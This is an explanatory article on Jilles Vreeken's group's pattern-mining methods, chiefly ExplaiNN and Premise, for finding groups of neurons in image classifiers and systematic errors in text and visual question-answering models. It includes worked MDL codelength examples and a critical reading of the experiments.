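# Jilles Vreeken's pattern mining for explaining neural networks and classifier errors

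## What pattern mining is and which questions about a model it can answer

Pattern mining is a branch of data mining that searches large tables of yes/no features for recurring combinations and presents them in readable form. Shopping records were an early use. Each row held one customer's purchases, and the output was a list of statements such as "people who buy bread and cheese usually buy butter". Researchers have since applied the same methods to machine learning models. A neural network computes its answers using many numbers that mean little to a person. Pattern mining can describe which parts of the network work together, or which inputs it gets wrong, in a short list of statements that a person can check.

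Jilles Vreeken leads the Exploratory Data Analysis group at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a German research centre where he has held a tenured post since 2018. According to CISPA, he received his doctorate in Utrecht in 2009 and is interested in causal inference, machine learning and data mining. On its CISPA page, the group asks how to discover new insight from data or models, learn robust and interpretable models, and draw reliable causal conclusions. In CISPA's German description, *Forschungsgruppe Vreeken*, it adds that it wants inherently interpretable causal models. Much of the work on neural networks comes from Vreeken's doctoral student Jonas Fischer, and *More than the sum of its parts* (Fischer, 2022) gives most of the definitions and measurements a newcomer needs.

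### From a network to a table

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from the layer before it and outputs one number, its activation. In many networks, a neuron outputs zero whenever its combined input is negative, so zero naturally counts as "off" and anything above zero as "on". Binarizing an activation means recording only whether the neuron is on or off. Here is an invented example with six images and three neurons, where A is in one layer and B and C are in the next.

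| Image | Activation of A | Activation of B | Activation of C | Transaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0 | {A, B} |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.3 | {A, B, C} |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | {A} |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | {C} |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | {A, B, C} |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | { } |

An item is one yes/no feature, here "neuron A is on". A transaction is the set of items true of one input, here an image. A pattern is a combination of items that recurs, such as A and B, which are on together in three of the six images. A rule X → Y means that the tail, Y, usually occurs where the head, X, does. A → B holds in three of the four images where A is on. A → C holds in two of those four, but this is uninformative because C is on in half of all the images anyway.

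Binarizing discards the strength of an activation. Image 3 barely activates A and image 5 activates it strongly, but both count as "on", and a later layer may well use the difference. Fischer accepts this loss to get statements that people can read directly.

A rule also describes an association, which need not be causal. A and B might both respond to stripes without A influencing B. To test for influence, a researcher can switch A off (an ablation), feed the same images through again, and see whether B or the network's final answer changes.

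### Why classical miners return millions of rules

Apriori, the classical algorithm from 1994, returns every rule that meets two thresholds set by the user, one for support and one for confidence. Support is the number of transactions that contain all the items of a rule, and confidence is the share of transactions with the head that also contain the tail. In the table above, A → B has a support of 3 and a confidence of 75%.

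However, it judges each rule on its own, so it can report a single regularity as thousands of rules. If ten neurons always switch on together, there are 57,002 ways to pick a head and a tail from them, and every resulting rule has perfect confidence. Fischer ran Apriori on Mushroom, a standard dataset that describes about 8,100 mushrooms by 119 yes/no features. He required at least 90% confidence and 10% frequency, and still got close to ten million rules, more than a thousand for each mushroom.

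Statistical tests alone do not solve this, because with so many candidates, a great many rules pass by chance. Fischer generated tables of pure noise, with 10,000 rows and 100 columns, in which a miner should find no rules. Kingfisher, a miner which keeps rules that pass a significance test, returned up to millions of rules. So did Hyper+, which looks for frequent patterns and tolerates some noise in them.

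### Choosing a whole set of rules by codelength

The alternative is to score the set of rules instead of the single rule. Vreeken and others had done this for plain patterns by 2011, using the Minimum Description Length (MDL) principle. Imagine a sender who must transmit the whole table to a receiver without losing anything. The sender may first describe some rules, which form the model M, and then use them to describe the data D more briefly. The total codelength, in bits, is

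L(D, M) = L(M) + L(D | M)

and the best set of rules is the one that makes this total smallest. A rule that repeats what another rule already covers lengthens the model and shortens nothing, so it drops out. A rule that fits a coincidence drops out too, provided the coincidence saves fewer bits than the rule costs.

Fischer and Vreeken quantify this with a log-binomial code. If the receiver already knows that B is on for k of n inputs, there are C(n, k) possible columns, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The sender numbers these columns in an agreed order and transmits the number of the correct one, which takes log₂ C(n, k) bits. In the toy table, B is on for three of six images, which gives 20 possible columns, or 4.3 bits. With the rule A → B, the sender only has to identify which three of A's four images also have B on, which takes 2 bits. This saves 2.3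 bits, but stating the rule takes about 9. The rule is therefore rejected under MDL, even though it looks good, because six images are too few to support it.

Two neurons, A and B, might each be on for 50 of 100 inputs. In one case, B is on for 45 of the 50 inputs where A is on and for 5 of the others. In another case, the neurons are independent, and B is on for 25 of the 50 inputs where A is on and for 25 of the others.

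| Bits for | B alone | A → B, 45 of 50 | A → B, 25 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B where A is on | – | 21.0 | 46.8 |
| B's remaining cases | 96.3 | 26.2 | 77.7 |
| Stating the rule | – | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Total | 96.3 | 57.0 | 134.3 |

In the case with strong association, the rule reduces the number of bits needed to encode B from 96 to about 47. Encoding the rule takes about 10 bits, so it saves about 39 bits overall. Those 10 bits consist of 1.5 bits each for the number of rules, the size of the head and the size of the tail, 1 bit each to name A and B, and 3.3 bits to encode how often the rule holds. Bits needed with or without the rule, such as the 96 for A, cancel out.

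When the neurons are independent, the rule makes the description longer, so MDL rejects it. This is partly because the sender locates B's remaining 25 cases among all 100 inputs instead of only the 50 where A is off. MDL would still reject the rule if the code used only those 50 inputs. B would then take 93.7 bits, less than 3 bits fewer than without the rule, while the rule itself takes 10. With the original formulas, the rule starts to shorten the total description when B is on in about 39 of A's 50 cases. This threshold doesn't have to be set by hand, and it changes with the amount of data.

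A rule's tail can hold several items, as in A → BC. In Fischer's worked example, encoding four items over 100 transactions takes 375.9 bits without any rule and 284.4 bits with that single rule.

Finding the best set of rules is harder than scoring one. With m items there are 3^m ways to form a rule, counting empty heads and tails, and any collection of these rules is a possible model. Fischer proved that the codelength is neither monotone nor submodular, so the usual shortcuts for searching such a space don't apply. Grab, the miner that he and Vreeken published in 2019, therefore searches greedily. It starts with the single items, tries merging pairs of existing rules, keeps the merge that shortens the description most, and stops when no merge shortens it further. The resulting set is good but not guaranteed to be the best.

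Grab returns few rules. It found 65 on Mushroom and none on pure noise. It also tolerates some errors in the data, because a rule may count as holding when an item of its tail is missing, though encoding the correction takes a few extra bits. A result from text shows that rules can express more than plain patterns. In abstracts from a data mining conference, Grab found a rule from "support" to "vector", "machine" and "SVM" (short for support vector machine, a type of classifier). "Support" has a second meaning in data mining, so it often appears without the other words. In abstracts from a machine learning journal, where that second meaning is rare, Grab found the same words as one unconditional pattern.

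Grab handles only conjunctions, meaning "all of these items". Mexican, which Fischer and Vreeken published in 2020, adds mutual exclusivity, meaning "one of these items but not several". Their motivation was biology, where two genes may substitute for each other, and their method can handle tens of thousands of features. Mutual exclusivity also matters for models. An image classifier gives each image one label, so a neuron that responds to both cats and dogs is associated with "cat or dog", not "cat and dog".

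### Matching the method to the question

What a miner can reveal about a model depends on what goes into the table. If the items are neurons and each transaction records which of them an input switches on, the miner can find neurons that act together. ExplaiNN does this, extending Grab's rules with alternatives. It requires access to the inside of the network, and it gives an overview across many inputs instead of explaining any one of them. If the items are features of the input, such as the words of a question, and a label marks each input as correctly or wrongly classified, the miner can find where the classifier fails. Premise does this by looking for combinations of words that are typical of the errors. It needs only the inputs and their labels, so it also works on models whose inner workings are hidden.

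Neither method explains why a model made one particular decision. The group developed iShap for that purpose and presented it at the data mining conference KDD in 2025. The popular method Shap splits a prediction into one contribution per feature, which can mislead when features interact. iShap groups the features that interact and gives each group a single contribution. For one forecast of high demand for rental bikes, Shap treated winter as raising the forecast and medium temperature as lowering it. In *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2024), iShap instead produced two groups that make sense: a warm, dry day for winter, and a Saturday with little wind.

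Image classifiers are usually explained with attribution maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered for the classifier's answer. These maps tend to highlight much of the image. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, written for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025) compute maps for several classes and compare them at each pixel, so that a zebra map keeps the pixels that favour "zebra" over the alternatives. They report improvements of up to a factor of two across 18 attribution methods and 7 network architectures. The benefit was uneven, at least in the first version of the work, *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps* (Walter, Vreeken and Fischer, 2025). With an older convolutional network and a grid of four images, the share of one method's highlighting that fell on the right image rose from 35% to 89%. But several methods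 did slightly worse with a vision transformer, a newer design, on a test that restores pixels in order of importance.

Another approach is to train a model that people can read from the start, so that it needs no separate explanation. *Neural Rule Lists* (Xu, Walter and Vreeken, NeurIPS 2025) presents NeuRules, which learns an ordered list of if-then-else rules and applies the first one that fits. These rules make predictions, unlike the associations that Grab finds. In a list learned from heart-disease data, one rule predicts "no" for a patient with a resting blood pressure below 151, a normal thalassemia result and an ST depression (a reading from a heart trace) below 2.65. NeuRules learns the thresholds, conditions and order of the rules together, while older methods fixed at least one of these beforehand or built the list greedily. Xu, Walter and Vreeken report that NeuRules consistently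 beats earlier rule learners, though not on every dataset. It scored 0.72 on German credit records, just ahead of the rest, but 0.57 on Covid intensive-care data, where the best older methods reached 0.64.

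## Finding groups of neurons that act together with ExplaiNN

Single neurons in an image classifier often mean little on their own, because the network spreads one feature over several of them. A researcher can generate a prototype, an image that strongly activates a chosen group of neurons, but first has to know which neurons belong together. A layer with thousands of neurons has too many combinations to try by hand, so ExplaiNN finds the groups automatically. Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in *What's in the Box?* (2021) and tested it on convolutional networks, which were then very common for images.

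Their main example is VGG-S, a network from 2014 that sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. An image first passes through convolutional layers, which apply small filters at every position. The last of these is CONV5. The result goes through two fully connected layers, FC6 and FC7, where every neuron receives input from the whole layer before it. It then reaches the output layer, which has one neuron per class. ExplaiNN works through these layers in the opposite order:

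1. Feed many images through the network and record the activations in two neighbouring layers.
2. Mark each neuron as on if its activation is above zero. In the output layer, only the neuron for the image's class counts as on.
3. Write one transaction per image with the items of both layers, and mine rules whose head lies in the later layer and whose tail lies in the earlier one.
4. Use the tails as heads for the next pair of layers. This gives chains from the output to FC7, then to FC6, then to CONV5.
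5. Generate one prototype for each tail, to get an idea of what the group responds to.

The arrow in a rule therefore points in the opposite direction to the forward pass. "Pug → neurons 12 and 40" means that these FC7 neurons are usually on when the class is pug, not that the network answers "pug" whenever they are on. For example, if a neuron is on for 45 of 50 pugs and for 2,000 images overall, the rule from pug to that neuron holds for 90% of pugs, but only about 2% of the images that activate the neuron show a pug.

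Step 2 can also hide a real association. If a neuron is weakly on for almost every image but very strongly on for dogs, the on/off table shows no link with dogs. *Prophecy* (2025), another rule extractor, lets the user choose whether its rules use on/off activations or the neurons' actual values.

### Rules that tolerate noise

Grab, the group's earlier miner, requires every item of a rule's head to be present, which is too strict for neurons. If a head has ten neurons and each is on in 90% of the relevant images, independently of the others, all ten are on in only 35% of those images, while at least eight are on in 93%.

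In ExplaiNN, a robust rule applies to an image if at least l of the items in its head are on, and it holds if at least k of the items in its tail are also on. If l is 1, any one item in the head is enough, while if l is the size of the head, all of them must be on. When the head lists several classes, l must be 1 because each image has only one class.

As in Grab, the codelength includes the bits needed to correct exceptions. ExplaiNN records these exceptions in two error matrices, each with a row for each image and a column for each tail neuron. The first marks tail neurons that are off in images where the rule holds, and the second marks tail neurons that are on in images where the rule applies but fails.

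Suppose the rule is A → BCDE and neuron A is on for 40 images. All four tail neurons are on in 20 of those images, exactly three are on in 10, and none are on in the other 10.

| | k = 4 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Images where the rule holds | 20 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Bits to say which images these are | 37.0 | 29.7 |
| Bits for tail neurons missing where it holds | 0 | 46.7 |
| Bits for tail neurons on where it fails | 72.9 | 0 |
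| Total | 109.9 | 76.4 |

Requiring three of the four neurons saves about 33 bits, so ExplaiNN would choose k = 3. It tries every value of k and keeps the one that gives the shortest description, so the user does not have to decide how much noise to allow.

### How the search works

An exhaustive search is infeasible because even two layers of three neurons each allow up to 2^576 sets of robust rules, by Fischer and colleagues' bound. ExplaiNN therefore builds rules with a single tail neuron and then merges them.

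For each tail neuron y, ExplaiNN lists the head items x for which y is on in more than a share θ of x's images. Suppose y is on for 90% of pugs, 85% of Pekinese, 80% of Lhasas and 30% of tabby cats, and θ is 50%. The list then contains the three dog breeds in that order. ExplaiNN tests pug alone, pug or Pekinese, and all three, rather than all seven possible combinations, and keeps the head that saves the most bits.

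ExplaiNN merges these rules to form groups of neurons. It considers merging two rules if their heads differ by at most μ items, and it tries both the union and the overlap of the heads. Suppose the search has found "pug or Pekinese → y₁" and "pug, Pekinese or Lhasa → y₂". Their heads differ by one item, so with μ ≥ 1 the candidates are "pug, Pekinese or Lhasa → y₁y₂" and "pug or Pekinese → y₁y₂". Like Grab, ExplaiNN adopts the merges that save the most bits until no merge saves any.

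Both thresholds make the search faster but less complete. A high θ can remove neurons that matter for only part of a class. If a neuron responds to one of three equally common coat colours in a breed, it is on for about a third of that breed's images, and a θ of 50% would exclude it. A low μ prevents rules from being merged when an early choice gave them slightly different heads. Setting θ to zero and μ to the combined size of the two heads gives the widest search, although it is still greedy. The thresholds also let users exclude rules too weak to be interesting.

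On ordinary hardware, ExplaiNN took minutes for small networks and up to six hours for ImageNet. It returned between a few hundred and 3,000 rules, with more for larger networks and later layers. 3,000 rules is a lot to read, even with redundant ones removed. Fischer later gave a worst-case running time that grows with the fourth power of the number of tail neurons, so a large layer could take 16 times as long if it doubled in size. In practice, the method handled several thousand neurons, but not a whole network at once. Fischer and colleagues released the C++ code in June 2021.

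### Does it find rules that are really there?

Nobody knows the correct rules for a real network in advance, so Fischer and colleagues first tested ExplaiNN on artificial data with planted rules. Each table had 10,000 samples and 10 to 500 planted rules, with up to five items in each head and tail. The rules held in 50% to 100% of the cases where they applied. When the heads consisted of mutually exclusive items, like classes, ExplaiNN recovered most of the planted rules exactly and returned no redundant ones.

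They then planted 100 rules whose head items occur together, and flipped between 0.1% and 10% of all entries at random. At 10%, the table contained more noise than signal. ExplaiNN still performed well when noise and signal were almost equal. This is good evidence that the search finds robust rules where they exist. However, the planted data had exactly the form that ExplaiNN looks for, and a network's activations may not.

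### What the rules found in image classifiers

The simplest real case was a small network that recognizes MNIST handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. In a convolutional layer, each filter has a separate activation at every position, so a rule can pick out an area of the image. For one filter in the first layer, the prototype looked like a maze and the average activation for each digit just looked like the digit, but the rules showed areas that several digits share, such as the top-left stroke of 4 and 9. A filter in the second layer responded to horizontal edges, with one group of positions for the top stroke of 0, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9. Another filter responded to the area around the digit instead of the digit itself.

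In VGG-S, many rules between the output and FC7 linked several classes to the same few neurons. The prototype descriptions in this table come from Fischer and colleagues.

| Classes in the head | Neurons in the tail | What the prototype shows |
|---|---|---|
| Seven dog breeds, including pug, Pekinese and Shih-Tzu | 5 | The breeds' characteristic face |
| Red fox, lesser panda | 2 | Shape and red colour of the ears |
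| Tiger beetle, damselfly | 2 | Insect legs and a shiny turquoise body |
| Jackfruit, squirrel monkey | 2 | A round shape with a distinct pattern |
| Two butterflies, agaric mushroom | 3 | Dotted wings that resemble a mushroom cap |

The dog faces are the best evidence for looking at groups. The prototype for all five neurons shows a recognizable face, while prototypes for the single neurons show hardly anything identifiable. Rules can also separate similar classes. Siberian huskies and malamutes share some FC7 neurons, whose prototype shows features common to both breeds. The neurons linked only to huskies produce a sharper head with more pointed ears, and those linked only to malamutes produce fluffier fur. ExplaiNN also found three groups of neurons for Great Danes that match three kinds of coat. *Exploring the Inner Life of Neural Networks with Robust Rules*, the supplement to the paper,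 shows that an ordinary prototype for the whole class blends the three coats into an unreadable image.

These readings depend on the prototypes, which may be misleading. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) fed class prototypes back into GoogLeNet, another network on which Fischer and colleagues tried ExplaiNN. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for photographs of a class differed about as much from those for the class's prototype as from those for photographs of unrelated classes. The prototype's activations became more similar to those for the class's photographs only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using prototypes to explore but not to confirm, and always combining them with real images.

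Their result means that the picture alone cannot show what the group responds to. It does not show that the dog face is wrong, because they tested prototypes of single output neurons, made with a different method from the one used for VGG-S. The rules are better supported, because ExplaiNN mines them from real images. A user can check a prototype by comparing photographs that activate the whole group with photographs from the same classes that do not.

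### Following a chain through the layers

For the class "totem pole", the chain leads to groups in FC7 and FC6 whose prototypes resemble the carved animals on these poles, and to filters in CONV5 that respond to vertical structures in the centre of the image and to eyes and roof-like shapes near the top. This seems a plausible account of how the network recognises a totem pole from its parts.

But even when both rules in a chain hold, its two ends may not be linked. Suppose a group in FC7 is on for 1,000 images, 50 of which show totem poles, and a group in FC6 is on for 800 of the 1,000. The rule from FC7 to FC6 then holds in 80% of cases, yet all 50 totem pole images could be among the 200 exceptions. This is easy to test by counting how often the whole chain holds on images of the class.

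Another chain starts from nine dog breeds, including the borzoi and the saluki. The prototypes for FC7 and FC6 show animals from the side, and CONV5 filters respond to paws at the bottom of the image and to shapes like dog faces and clouds at the top. Fischer and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting because side views are common in the training photographs of these breeds. The chain suggests what to test, but it doesn't show that the network does worse on new images, which is what overfitting means. Establishing that would require comparing the network's accuracy on side views of these dogs with its accuracy on other views.

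### Cutting the weights that the rules select

The evidence so far shows only associations. Fischer and colleagues therefore tested whether VGG-S needs the neurons in its rules. For each class c, they found every FC7 neuron in the tail of a rule whose head includes c and set its weight to c's output neuron to zero. They then measured how many images of c the network still classified correctly. For comparison, they set the same number of weights to zero, chosen at random from all those leading to c's output neuron.

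For every class, accuracy fell much further with the weights selected by the rules than with the random ones, in most cases to zero. The network then often predicted a closely related class, mistaking fire salamanders for spotted salamanders, barbells for dumbbells and palaces for monasteries. This is the strongest result in the paper because it shows that the rules identify connections the classification depends on.

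How much more it shows depends on the comparison, and random weights are a weak control. The score of a class is a weighted sum,

score(c) = b(c) + Σ w(y, c) · a(y)

where a(y) is the activation of neuron y, w(y, c) is its weight to class c, and b(c) is a constant. Cutting a weight removes one term of this sum. ExplaiNN selects neurons that are usually on for the class, and many of them probably have large positive weights to it. A random neuron is often off for those images, so its term is zero and cutting it changes nothing. Any method that picked active neurons with large weights would beat this control, whether or not the neurons form a meaningful group.

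Accuracy may also fall to zero after a smaller change in scores than it seems. Suppose a class wins with a score of 20 against 18 for its closest rival. Cutting a single term worth 3 lowers its score to 17, so the image is misclassified even though the class has kept 85% of its score. Fischer plots the 90% quantile of accuracy after random cuts, so about nine in ten of these cuts left accuracy at or below the plotted value. The accuracy after the most damaging random cuts would be more informative.

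A harder test would rank the neurons by their average contribution to the class, w(y, c) · a(y), and cut the same number from the top of that list. If cutting the neurons in the rules did about as much damage, the rules would have identified the important neurons without using the weights. Testing whether the neurons act as a group would also require comparing the effect of cutting them together with the sum of their separate effects, using the class score instead of accuracy.

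*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), a later method, selects neurons by their influence from the start. It looks for the neurons whose removal most changes which image patches activate a neuron in the next layer, then sorts them into groups. Cao and colleagues say they are the first to explain networks using groups of neurons as the basic unit, although ExplaiNN had linked such groups across layers four years earlier. In one layer of GoogLeNet, switching off the selected neurons reduced accuracy almost to zero, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. This comparison has the same weakness as ExplaiNN's. But Cao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, switching off all but the selected neurons, and the network kept much more of its accuracy than when they kept random ones. This adds useful evidence that the selected neurons alone provide much of what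 the network needs.

### What changes when a network learns a new task

Fischer and colleagues also compared the original VGG-S with a version fine-tuned, or trained further, on Oxford Flowers, a dataset of about 8,000 photographs of 102 kinds of flower. They mined rules from the output to the last fully connected layer and generated prototypes for the same groups of neurons in both networks. The prototypes had almost identical shapes and patterns, though the colours were somewhat weaker in the original network. In both networks, some prototypes even contained features that look like eyes or beaks, presumably learned from the animals in ImageNet.

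The ExplaiNN paper concludes that fine-tuning mostly rerouted existing features to new classes instead of creating new ones. Fischer's dissertation is more careful where it presents the result, saying only that this might indicate that the original network already contained the information. The careful version seems right to me, since the evidence consists of similar-looking prototypes for selected groups. Comparing the activations of both networks on the same flower photographs would test the claim directly.

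### Negative dependencies and bias

ExplaiNN's rules show which neurons are on together, but they can't directly express that one neuron is on when another is off. Even the "husky but not malamute" neurons were found by comparing rules. Tim Kruse took up this limit in a 2024 bachelor thesis in Vreeken's group on why a neural network classifies some inputs as anomalies. Its starting point, according to CISPA, was that existing approaches find only a few patterns of neurons that are on together and cannot easily reveal negative dependencies.

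Kruse instead looked for sets of neurons with high mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one neuron's state from another's. The usual estimate of mutual information is biased, so Kruse used one based on codelengths. The resulting sets were important for the anomaly detector and indicated which samples it had learned reliably. However, they are less readable, because two neurons that are never on together can score as highly as two that always are, and the user cannot tell these cases apart from the score alone.

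Anton Voran's 2024 bachelor thesis builds on ExplaiNN to find whether and where a network processes information in a biased way. Voran collects the connected rules that lead from a label back through the network, and measures how much these flows differ between labels. According to CISPA, the method shows which parts of the network cause the bias, and intervening on the neurons there can adjust it. This is a good use of ExplaiNN because the rules narrow thousands of neurons down to a few candidates, which the intervention then tests. For networks too large for ExplaiNN's search, the group has since developed ExplaiNNaPs, a trainable miner that links learned concepts instead of single neurons.

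## Finding where a classifier fails systematically with Premise

Unlike ExplaiNN, Premise needs no access to a network's activations. Vreeken and Fischer developed it with Michael Hedderich and Dietrich Klakow of Saarland University. Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors*, tested it on text, where each item is a word. Using it takes five steps:

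1. Run the classifier on inputs with known answers and mark each one right or wrong.
2. Write each input as a transaction that contains its words. This discards their order.
3. Mine patterns that occur mostly in the wrong inputs, or mostly in the right ones.
4. Read each pattern next to a few inputs that contain it, and form a guess about the cause.
5. Act on the guess, for example by adding training data or fixing the preprocessing, and see whether the errors become rarer.

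In the paper's toy example, a classifier answers five questions about pictures of birds and gets three wrong. "How" and "many" occur together in two questions, and the classifier gets both wrong. "Ducks" occurs in four questions, but the classifier gets two right and two wrong, so the word doesn't help explain the errors.

### Patterns with alternatives

A Premise pattern joins one or more clauses with AND. Each clause is a single word or a list of alternatives, exactly one of which must be present. The pattern (what, (color or colour)) matches both "what color is the bench" and "what colour is the bench". Without alternatives, a miner would have to report the two spellings separately and might miss the rarer one because it occurs too infrequently.

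Alternatives require extra bits, because the sender has to specify which word occurs in which question. Suppose the pattern holds in 40 wrongly answered questions, 35 with "color" and 5 with "colour". Specifying which of the 40 contain "color" takes 19.3 bits. "Colour" needs no further bits, since it must be in the remaining five.

Mexican, the group's earlier miner, searches the data itself for mutually exclusive items. Premise instead takes its alternatives from word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers that are close together for words with similar uses. The embeddings come from a large collection of web text and are independent of the classifier. For each word, Premise tries adding its nearest neighbour, then the two nearest, and so on up to five. This is fast, but neighbours are not always synonyms. The nearest neighbours of "color" include "purple" and "gray", and those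 of "say" include "know" and "want".

### When a word is worth reporting

Premise uses the MDL principle, but assumes that the receiver already knows which inputs the classifier got wrong. The sender can then encode a pattern separately for the misclassified and correctly classified inputs, which saves bits if the pattern is much more common in one group.

In an invented example, a classifier answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. The word "number" occurs in 60 of the questions. The table compares a case where 50 of those 60 answers are wrong with a case where 12 are wrong, which is 20%, the same as the overall error rate.

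| Bits for "number" | 50 of 60 wrong | 12 of 60 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without a pattern | 323.2 | 323.2 |
| Among the 200 wrong questions | 158.3 | 62.4 |
| Among the 800 right questions | 74.6 | 257.9 |
| Stating the pattern | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Total with the pattern | 259.1 | 346.5 |

In the first case, separate encoding takes 233 bits instead of 323, a saving of 90 bits, which is far more than the 26 bits needed to state the pattern. In the second case it saves only 3 bits, so Premise rejects the pattern. Of the 26 bits, about 15 identify the word in a vocabulary of 1,000, 9 encode the two counts, and 1.5 encode the number of clauses.

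If k of the 60 questions are wrong, the saving from separate encoding is

log₂ C(1000, 60) − log₂ C(200, k) − log₂ C(800, 60 − k)

This equals −log₂ of the probability that exactly k of the 60 would be wrong if the word had nothing to do with the errors. A saving of 90 bits therefore corresponds to a probability of 1 in 2⁹⁰.

If 24 of the 60 questions were wrong, twice the usual rate, separate encoding would save about 13 bits, but Premise would still leave out "number". It starts to report the word only when about 31 of the 60 are wrong. A missing pattern is therefore not evidence that the classifier handles those inputs well, especially when the word is rare.

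### Why the search also needs a significance test

Premise starts with single words only. In each round it evaluates encoding a word separately for correctly and incorrectly classified inputs, pairing two words, adding a word to an existing pattern, or merging two patterns. It then chooses greedily, as Grab does, and removes any patterns it has merged.

Each candidate must also pass Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely a split at least this uneven between correctly and incorrectly classified inputs would be if the pattern were unrelated to the errors. Premise requires a probability below 1%. The test adds little for single words because the codelength criterion is already stricter. With 24 of 60 inputs misclassified, for instance, the probability is about 0.02%.

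Fisher's test matters a great deal for combinations of words. Suppose "fire" and "hydrant" always occur together, in 60 of the 1,000 questions, and the classifier gets 12 of those 60 wrong. Encoding the two words separately takes 646 bits. Encoding them as one pattern takes about 363, including the bits needed to state the pattern, simply because the words occur together. If Premise used codelength alone, it would accept this pattern even though it has no connection with the errors. Fisher's test filters it out. This probably explains why Premise's score fell from above 0.92 to between 0.3 and 0.4 when Hedderich and colleagues removed the test in an experiment on text with planted patterns.

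The paper calls Premise free of hyperparameters, settings that the user has to choose, but this is true only in the sense that the settings stayed the same in every experiment. Besides the 1% threshold and the limit of five neighbours, Premise has a minimum overlap of 0.3 for paired words, a maximum overlap of 0.05 for alternatives, and a minimum similarity for neighbours. Anyone who relies on a pattern should check whether Premise still finds it when these values change.

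### Recovering planted patterns

As with ExplaiNN, the first tests used artificial data with a known answer. The standard table had 10,000 rows, half of them marked as errors, and 1,000 items. The planted patterns contained two to five items and occurred about 150 times each, with 90% of those occurrences either among the errors or among the correct predictions. Hedderich and colleagues then varied the number of items, the share of errors, the strength of the link between patterns and errors, and the noise. They scored the results by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of reported patterns that are real with the share of real patterns that the miner reports.

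Premise scored close to 1 throughout on a lenient version of F1 that gives credit for fragments of patterns. Subgroup discovery, which returns the patterns most strongly linked to a label, mostly scored below 0.4, although the researchers gave it the number and length of the patterns to find. Cortana, another subgroup discovery tool, mostly scored below 0.6.

They also planted 12 patterns in about 3,400 real sentences, where some words are far more common than others. Premise scored above 0.92 on the strict F1, even when up to 20% of the sentences were marked as errors for no reason. For patterns with alternatives it scored close to 0.9. That result is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers gave the alternatives in each clause similar embeddings, which real synonyms don't always have.

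### What two question-answering models get wrong

Hedderich and colleagues analysed two models for visual question answering, the task of answering a written question about an image. Visual7W chose the correct answer from four options 54% of the time, and the newer LXMERT scored 70% on a different version of the task. Each model produced between 25,000 and 29,000 answers, which Premise mined for patterns.

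| Method | What it returns | Patterns for Visual7W | Patterns for LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | A set chosen by codelength | 55 | 75 |
| Decision tree | Every path through the tree | 4,309 | 3,371 |
| SPuManTE | All patterns that pass a significance test | 575 | 951 |
| Subgroup discovery | As many as the user requests | 100 | 100 |
| Classy | A list of rules, mostly with one word | 19 | 36 |
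| Cortana | Subgroups above a quality threshold | 15 | 2 |
| Grab | A set of rules chosen by codelength | 1 | 1 |

Premise found 55 patterns for Visual7W and 75 for LXMERT, but only 29 and 41 of these describe errors; the rest describe correct answers. A person can read that many error patterns in an afternoon. Subgroup discovery often expressed one cause of error in ten or more ways, though the number of patterns alone does not show which method is right.

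Many of Premise's patterns suggest a skill the model lacks. Visual7W and LXMERT both failed on (how, many), which suggests they count poorly, a weakness other researchers had already found by hand. Visual7W also failed on (what, (color or colors or colour)) and on questions about position, such as (on, top, of). LXMERT had trouble with "number", as in "What is the pitchers number?", and with (letter or letters), both of which require reading text in the image.

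Premise found patterns for colour and position only for Visual7W, which Hedderich and colleagues take as a sign that LXMERT handles them better. This is plausible, but the two models answered different questions, and a moderate weakness may be too small for Premise to report.

The patterns for correct answers were just as useful, because they revealed two problems that the errors alone would not have shown. Visual7W did well on (clock, time) only because its vocabulary was too small to contain most clock times. The dataset therefore gave "UNK", a placeholder for unknown words, as the correct answer, and the model was marked correct for choosing it without reading the clock. Similarly, the answer to "who took the photo" was nearly always "photographer".

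Users can also add other facts as items. When the researchers added the correct answer to each transaction, they found that Visual7W tended to be right about when a picture was taken if the answer was "daytime" or "nighttime", and wrong if it was "morning", "afternoon", "evening" or "lunchtime". The model can apparently distinguish light from dark but not different parts of the day.

None of these patterns establishes the cause of the errors. Errors on (how, many) might come from poor counting, crowded images, or wrong answer options that are close to the right one. The transactions contained the words of the question but nothing about the image, so the patterns fit all three explanations. A user could distinguish them by asking the model to count one, three and ten objects in otherwise similar images. A pattern with alternative words can also merge different problems. One Visual7W pattern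 combines "what does" with "say", "like", "think", "know" or "want", so it covers both reading a sign and guessing what a person wants.

### Repairing an entity recognizer

Hedderich and colleagues took their study of named entity recognition, the task of marking names of people, places and organizations in text, as far as step 5. A widely used neural model scored an F1 of 0.93 on CoNLL03, the dataset it was trained for, and 0.61 on OntoNotes, which covers more kinds of text. They mined the model's errors in 16,000 OntoNotes sentences with 23,000 different words.

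Vreeken and his colleagues compared Premise with Anchors, which explains one prediction at a time by finding words that are enough to keep the model's answer the same. Anchors has to query the model repeatedly for every error, which took several days on a modern graphics processor. It returned 4,100 different patterns, many of them long and specific to one sentence. Premise returned 190 within four hours on an ordinary desktop processor. The comparison is a little unfair to Anchors, which is meant to explain individual answers, not summarize thousands of them.

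Some of the 190 patterns had little to do with the model's ability to recognize names. The codes for left and right brackets formed one pattern because the two datasets write brackets differently. (Wall, Street) appeared because the datasets label such names differently. "God", "Jesus" and "Samuel" led to Bible passages in which OntoNotes labels no names, so the model lost points for correctly finding names there. Part of the fall from 0.93 to 0.61 therefore reflects the data, and more training would be the wrong response to that part.

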